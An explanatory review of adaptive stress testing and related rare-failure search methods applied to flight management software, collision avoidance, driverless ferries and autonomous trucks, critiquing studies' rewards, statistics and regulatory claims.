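GE Aviation and GE's research center supported the next major aviation study through the Stanford Center for AI Safety. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a trajectory predictor from a commercial system that was still in development. The predictor takes a list of waypoints and the winds along the way, and computes the path that the autopilot will follow.

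The search chose 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the wind at each. The predictor computes the whole path at once, so Moss and colleagues changed the tree search to run the predictor only after choosing every waypoint. They counted a failure when the arc length the predictor gave for a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the radius and angle it gave for the same turn.

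They compared AST with Monte Carlo simulation, the cross-entropy method, and routes from a navigation database, where the developers already looked for failures. The cross-entropy method is a kind of importance sampling that repeatedly shifts its distribution toward the most promising runs.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation database | 0 | none |
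| Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| AST | 4,394 | 61 |

Moss and colleagues note that some of the 4,394 failures differ only slightly, so there are fewer distinct bugs than failures. After about 500 runs, the search began to exploit the failures it had already found. Many involve two identical waypoints in a row. In a subtler case, two waypoints lie 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn runs about three nautical miles past its intended end. The developers would want to know about that error, but it is unclear whether it would endanger a flight, because the study didn't run the rest of the flight management system and the real routes in the database produced no failures.

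The reward is questionable as well. Moss and colleagues add the log-likelihood to a measure of severity and multiply the sum by 100 if the run fails. Multiplying raises the score only when the sum is positive. With a log-likelihood of −200, a mild failure of severity 50 scores −15,000, while a safe run with a miss distance of 50 scores −250. The reward could therefore steer the search away from mild failures. Moss and colleagues also report that the failures AST found were about ten times as likely as those Monte Carlo found. But they define this figure as a ratio of log-likelihoods, and the values in their results table can't be that. They look more like ratios of the likelihoods themselves.

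Other aviation teams have used the method on related software. Moss and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Lee and others added sensor noise to a full flight management system on a simulated aircraft. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel report in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* that Lipkis and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to test ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, and found failures that helped refine it. The people who invented AST did much of this work. Lee, who works at NASA, and Kochenderfer co-wrote both flight management studies.

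### What regulators require

Lee and colleagues write that their results "contributed to the certification case of ACAS X". This is plausible, but it doesn't mean that a regulator asked for AST. In their review, Katz and colleagues describe AST as a way to find weaknesses and guide improvements during development, and they say that such testing gives no guarantees. Kochenderfer is an author of both papers, so this more modest description comes partly from someone who also made the certification claim.

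Katz and colleagues describe a route to approval with several stages. The developers spent 15 months alternating between simulation and adjustments to the logic. They flew 279 scripted encounters, and later a nine-month evaluation across the United States, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe reviewed the evidence and published minimum performance standards by consensus. The FAA then told manufacturers how to meet them, and each manufacturer has to show that its equipment complies before installing it on a given type of aircraft. AST can add to the evidence at the simulation stage, but Katz and colleagues describe no requirement to use it.

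For flight management software, too, Moss and colleagues propose AST for finding failures during development, not for final certification, which relies on tests of the system's written requirements under a software standard called DO-178C. In the presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems*, FAA official Maggard (2023) also applies DO-178C to ACAS X. Software that could silently give a wrong advisory, or none, has to meet the standard's Level B.

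RTCA, the US standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on September 20, 2018, but airlines have been slow to switch. The FAA's instructions for manufacturers took effect in February 2020. By September 2023, according to Maggard, nobody had obtained or applied for certification under them. US rules allowed either system, while European rules still required TCAS. Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the mandated system in 2025. ACAS X is now on commercial aircraft, according to a 2026 commentary from the International Federation of Airworthiness, though the number of aircraft is harder to establish. If so, the first approvals came after Maggard's presentation.

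Pressure to adopt ACAS X has grown since January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. In 2026 the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft of types already required to carry collision avoidance equipment. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* describes a bill that would make the FAA study whether ACAS X could give alerts at lower altitudes. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported in November that House and Senate lawmakers had agreed on requirements for equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts. None of these proposals covers how developers must test the equipment.

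### Ships and language models

Outside aviation and road vehicles, AST is most developed at sea, largely through the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, where Ole Mengshoel, one of AST's inventors, works. Vatle and colleagues tested an earlier version of the software behind milliAmpere 2, a driverless ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers in Trondheim in 2022. At first, most failures were other boats ramming the ferry while it stood still, so the team changed the definition of failure to require that the ferry be moving. About 8% to 9% of simulations then ended in a collision, which they say increases confidence in the ferry, although a failure rate from a directed search can't really support that. In November 2026, Sitorus and colleagues reported collisions in 68 of 100 traffic situations, but they were testing a simplified avoidance system that they knew could not handle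 several threats at once. Over five training runs, their recurrent network averaged 66.8%, barely more than the 65.2% of a network without memory. Work on language models is at an earlier stage. Katz and colleagues cite AST-Prompter, a 2025 tool that searches for unsafe prompts that also read like probable text, so likelihood still guides the search. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists a project that would use AST to test large language models automatically and classify their failures.

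## How to judge the failures found: evidence from road vehicles

A simulated crash is most useful to an engineer if the vehicle could have avoided it, it differs from the crashes already found, and something like it could plausibly happen on the road. The truck study by Warner and colleagues is a good test of these criteria because they ran AST on a commercial driving planner, which they say nobody had done before.

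Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, funded the study through the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and three of the nine authors work there. Torc's *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025) announced that the company had joined the center, which lets it sponsor and coauthor research, and that it planned to enter the market in 2027. In FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* (2025), Jerry Lopez, Torc's senior director of safety assurance and a coauthor of the study, said that fog, dust, rain and blocked cameras distort what the truck perceives, and that Torc wants its planner to find a safe path anyway.

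### The truck and the car that cuts in

In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of a truck on a highway. The search varies only where the truck's software perceives the car to be, adding one error along the road and another across it at each step. The sideways error has a standard deviation of 20 centimeters plus 0.6% of the sideways distance between the vehicles. A failure is a collision with the car.

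Warner and colleagues compared AST with Monte Carlo simulation and diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues presented DiFS in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024). Unlike AST, DiFS is designed to reproduce the whole range of failures, with more likely failures appearing more often.

It uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by practicing on examples that noise has gradually destroyed. In DiFS the examples are sequences of disturbances, each labeled with its miss distance:

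1. The tester draws sequences from the disturbance model, simulates them and records how close each came to a failure.
2. The diffusion model trains on the most dangerous share of them, such as the worst 30%.
3. The tester requests new sequences with smaller miss distances and simulates those too.
4. The cutoff moves closer to failure, and the model trains again on every sequence that meets it. This repeats until the cutoff reaches failure itself.

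The truck results were:

| | Monte Carlo | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collisions during training | none | 877 | 24 |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Share of evaluation runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability in evaluation | none given | −2,870 | −1,491 |

Warner and colleagues write that AST and DiFS found failures in 300 runs each, while Monte Carlo found none in 2,000. But AST and DiFS had each already used 1,000 training runs, so the fair figure is 1,300. Tuning AST took another 4,500 runs across 15 settings. The conclusion still holds, because the truck also crashed often during training and tuning. Even AST's two worst settings caused collisions in 3% of their 300 runs.

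The clean Monte Carlo result is weaker evidence of the planner's reliability. By the 3/*n* bound, it is compatible with a collision in one of every 670 such cut-ins. Each run took about 47 seconds on a cloud machine that cost $1.20 an hour, so 300,000 runs would cost about $4,700 and, if all were clean, would lower the bound to one in 100,000. Warner and colleagues say their simulation environment limited the total running time.

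### Could the vehicle have avoided the crash?

Warner and colleagues calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid a collision. They judged a collision physically unavoidable if the required deceleration exceeded 7 meters per second squared, the truck's limit. By this test, four of the nine DiFS collisions in the evaluation were unavoidable and five were planner failures. They give no such breakdown for AST's collisions.

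The test may be too lenient toward the planner, because a truck that brakes late needs to brake harder. On average, the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Another danger sign, a projected collision within 1.5 seconds, appeared 2.24 seconds before impact. Some of the four collisions might have been avoidable if the truck had reacted to the earlier sign, assuming its distorted view of the car would have revealed the danger.

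Unavoidable crashes are a bigger problem when the search controls other road users. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, a review of test methods by Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), includes two extreme examples. AV-Fuzzer, a tool that steers the surrounding vehicles, produced 192 accidents, and those vehicles were to blame for 151 of them. In another test, which placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed, the surrounding vehicles were to blame for all 1,109 accidents.

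One remedy is to make the reward depend on whether the car was to blame. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) did this for a car at a crosswalk in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that defines safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe. Their version of AST counts a collision as a failure only if the car responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the run. The car was blameless in most of the collisions found with the ordinary reward, but it behaved improperly in all of those found with the RSS reward, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

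How a failure is judged depends on what the rules assume about braking and reaction times. Corso and colleagues set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car had no delay. A real car does have a delay, so judging it by the same setting would be unfair.

Li and colleagues prefer to rule out impossible tests in advance. They choose situations in which the tested vehicle must yield and the others obey traffic rules, then calculate the hardest case that still has a safe solution. They also warn that a vehicle that passes a hard test may fail easier ones, as most of the eight open autopilots they tested did.

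### Are the failures different from one another?

Corso and colleagues also ran ordinary AST on a crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures it returned, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. This is *mode collapse*, the tendency to keep returning one kind of failure. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) attributes it to AST's objective, which has a single best answer. With enough training, all the top results become minor variations on that answer, whichever learning algorithm the tester uses.

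Corso and colleagues addressed this with a bonus for failures whose paths were far from those of earlier failures. Of the 25 failures this search found, four involved a car that braked too little for a pedestrian, and six involved the second car following the first too closely. The pedestrian still caused the other 15. The researchers left combining this bonus with the RSS reward to future work.

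DiFS avoids the problem by aiming for the whole distribution of failures. Delecki and colleagues tested this on a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad about once in 1.8 million landings. They ran two billion Monte Carlo simulations to collect 1,000 failures for comparison. DiFS generated failures similar to 88% of these, while AST generated failures similar to only 3%. However, AST produced failures in 91% of its runs, against 67% for DiFS, so a method can produce failures often and still find little variety.

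Warner and colleagues say that DiFS found varied failures on the truck, but this is less clear because they give no measure of variety for its nine collisions. They trained it on only 1,000 runs, whereas Delecki and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 per problem. The shorter training probably explains much of the drop in its failure share from 67% to 3%.

*Dynasto* (2026) varies the starting conditions as well, combining reinforcement learning, which controls another vehicle's behavior, with an evolutionary search over the initial scene. Whatever the method, testers should group similar failures before counting them. Li and colleagues cite a tool called DoppelTest, which produced 52 accidents, only four of them distinct. The rest differed only in objects that did not affect how the tested vehicle drove.

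Warner and colleagues used *principal component analysis* (PCA) to group 300 of the failures AST found. Each failure is a long list of position errors, one pair per step, and PCA finds the few patterns that account for most of the differences between the lists. They sorted the results into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tested. An engineer can therefore study three sequences instead of 300 and check a repair against them.

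But the three groups may not be three distinct faults. The clustering method, K-means, produces as many groups as the analyst requests, and the first three patterns explain only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. Warner and colleagues also conclude that errors along the road matter more than sideways errors, partly because they vary more between failures. That doesn't follow, since an error that every collision requires would hardly vary between failures. Their eigenfailures show that a collision requires the car to appear too far left, which is a sideways error. Because all 300 failures came from AST, the analysis doesn't cover the kinds of failure that AST missed.

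### How likely are they?

AST apparently did not find the most likely failure on the truck, although it is designed to. The sequences it found had an average log-probability about 1,380 lower than those found by DiFS, which at face value makes a typical DiFS sequence 10<sup>599</sup> times as likely as a typical AST one. The figures are not strictly comparable, because each is a sum over the steps before a collision and the runs differ in length, so an average per step would be fairer.

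The eigenfailures also suggest that AST did not find the most likely failures. Before shifting the car's apparent position to the left, AST shifted it to the right, which did nothing to cause the collision and made the sequence less likely. More training might have helped, since AST's average log-probability had improved from −4,506 during training to −2,870 afterward.

Even a perfect AST result would not give the failure probability, which is the integral of the density over all failing sequences. Lipkis and Agogino point out that the density of one sequence doesn't show how many similar sequences also fail. Warner and colleagues use "importance sampling" in their title, but they mean only that AST and DiFS concentrate on failures. They don't reweight the results, as they would need to do to get a probability.

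Suppose a sensor glitches in one run in 10,000, and the car crashes in a fifth of the runs with a glitch and in no others. The true failure probability is one in 50,000. A tester who makes the glitch occur in half of 1,000 runs will see about 100 crashes. Glitches are 5,000 times too common in these runs, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.02 crashes in 1,000 runs, or one in 50,000, which matches the true probability. Ordinary Monte Carlo would need about 5 million runs to see 100 crashes.

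Now suppose the car also crashes in one of every 10,000 runs without a glitch. The true probability is then six times higher. But the tester has only about 500 runs without a glitch, so the chance that any of them ends in a crash is about 5%. The estimate will usually be six times too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results. Mode collapse is therefore dangerous here, because a search that finds only one kind of failure is a poor guide to where to sample.

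Lipkis and Agogino use AST to guide the sampling. At each step, they usually draw from a copy of the disturbance model centered on the disturbance AST would choose, and occasionally from the original. They tested this on a toy model of an aircraft in gusty wind, where the probability of drifting off the runway is known to be 4.0 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million sampling runs, their estimate was 3.3 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. Monte Carlo would need over a trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure.

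They warn that an undertrained search consistently underestimates the probability and that the method works less well on long runs. A run's weight is the product of one ratio per step, so over hundreds of steps a few runs can dominate the total. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees that hold for a finite number of runs, whereas the usual error bars become reliable only as the number of runs grows.

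*Subset simulation* instead splits a rare event into several less rare ones. The tester might first estimate how often the gap between two vehicles falls below 10 meters, then how often it falls below 5 meters in the runs that got that far, and so on down to contact. If there are five levels and a tenth of the runs pass each one, the failure probability is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000. To get enough runs at each level, the tester makes small random changes to runs that have already reached it. With 1,000 runs per level, the estimate takes about 5,000 runs. The same number of Monte Carlo runs would have a 5% chance of including any failures.

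However, errors at each level multiply. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) cautions that too few samples per level can make the result substantially wrong. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), compared a version of this approach with Monte Carlo, giving both the same number of simulations. On a rocket landing, its relative mean-square error was 0.03, against 1.10 for Monte Carlo. On a small car that has to climb a hill, its error was 0.54, against 0.24 for Monte Carlo, because the failures formed an irregular region that small changes explored badly. Sinha and colleagues' own method did better than both on each problem, but it also requires information on how small changes in the disturbances affect safety, which many simulators can't provide directly.

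### Would they happen on the road?

Warner and colleagues say that the gap between simulation and reality remains unexplored. Their upper bound on sensor noise doesn't close this gap, because the specification behind it limits the size of the errors but not how long they last. If a sensor's sideways errors have a standard deviation of 20 centimeters and are independent, the chance that they average at least 20 centimeters to the left over 20 steps is about one in 260,000. If a misaligned sensor with the same standard deviation repeats one error at every step, the chance is about one in six. Both sensors meet the specification, and a lasting shift to the left is what causes the truck to crash.

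The simulator can also produce crashes that are not real failures. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator. They classed 230 as valid failures of the driving system, 299 as realistic close calls, and 690 as artifacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the map. They propose testing until new runs stop revealing new kinds of valid failure.

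Sorting failures this way takes judgment. In a check of 141 events, Cui and colleagues' labels agreed only 41% of the time, mainly because they differed on which failures were duplicates. They did agree on which events were artifacts.

Practitioners have similar doubts about realism. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 recent testing papers to 21 practitioners at one large carmaker. None of the papers was about AST, but four used reinforcement learning to create dangerous scenarios. The practitioners thought two of these four might produce unrealistic scenarios, but found a third, which coordinates several surrounding vehicles, highly relevant. They also valued Li and colleagues' method of calculating the hardest manageable case. When five of the practitioners rated the importance of open questions, the credibility of simulation scored 4.2 out of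 5.

The company already uses techniques similar to subset simulation, but the practitioners said that these techniques are limited in scenarios with many variables. Much of its test library consists of recorded drives that engineers can't freely alter, whereas AST needs a simulator that responds to each new disturbance.

The two top-rated questions, both at 4.4, concerned *end-to-end* systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. One was how to argue that testing is complete. Companies need to argue this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to deploy. In FreightWaves' *Torc partners with EdgeCase to develop comprehensive driverless safety case*, Torc's chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, called the safety case the industry's best practice.

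End-to-end systems would also make a search like the one on the truck much harder. Warner and colleagues had to vary only two numbers per step, because the planner received the car's position as a separate input. An end-to-end system may have no such input, so a tester would have to disturb the camera images, which contain millions of pixels. By comparison, the largest problem on which Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS had 1,200 variables in an entire run.
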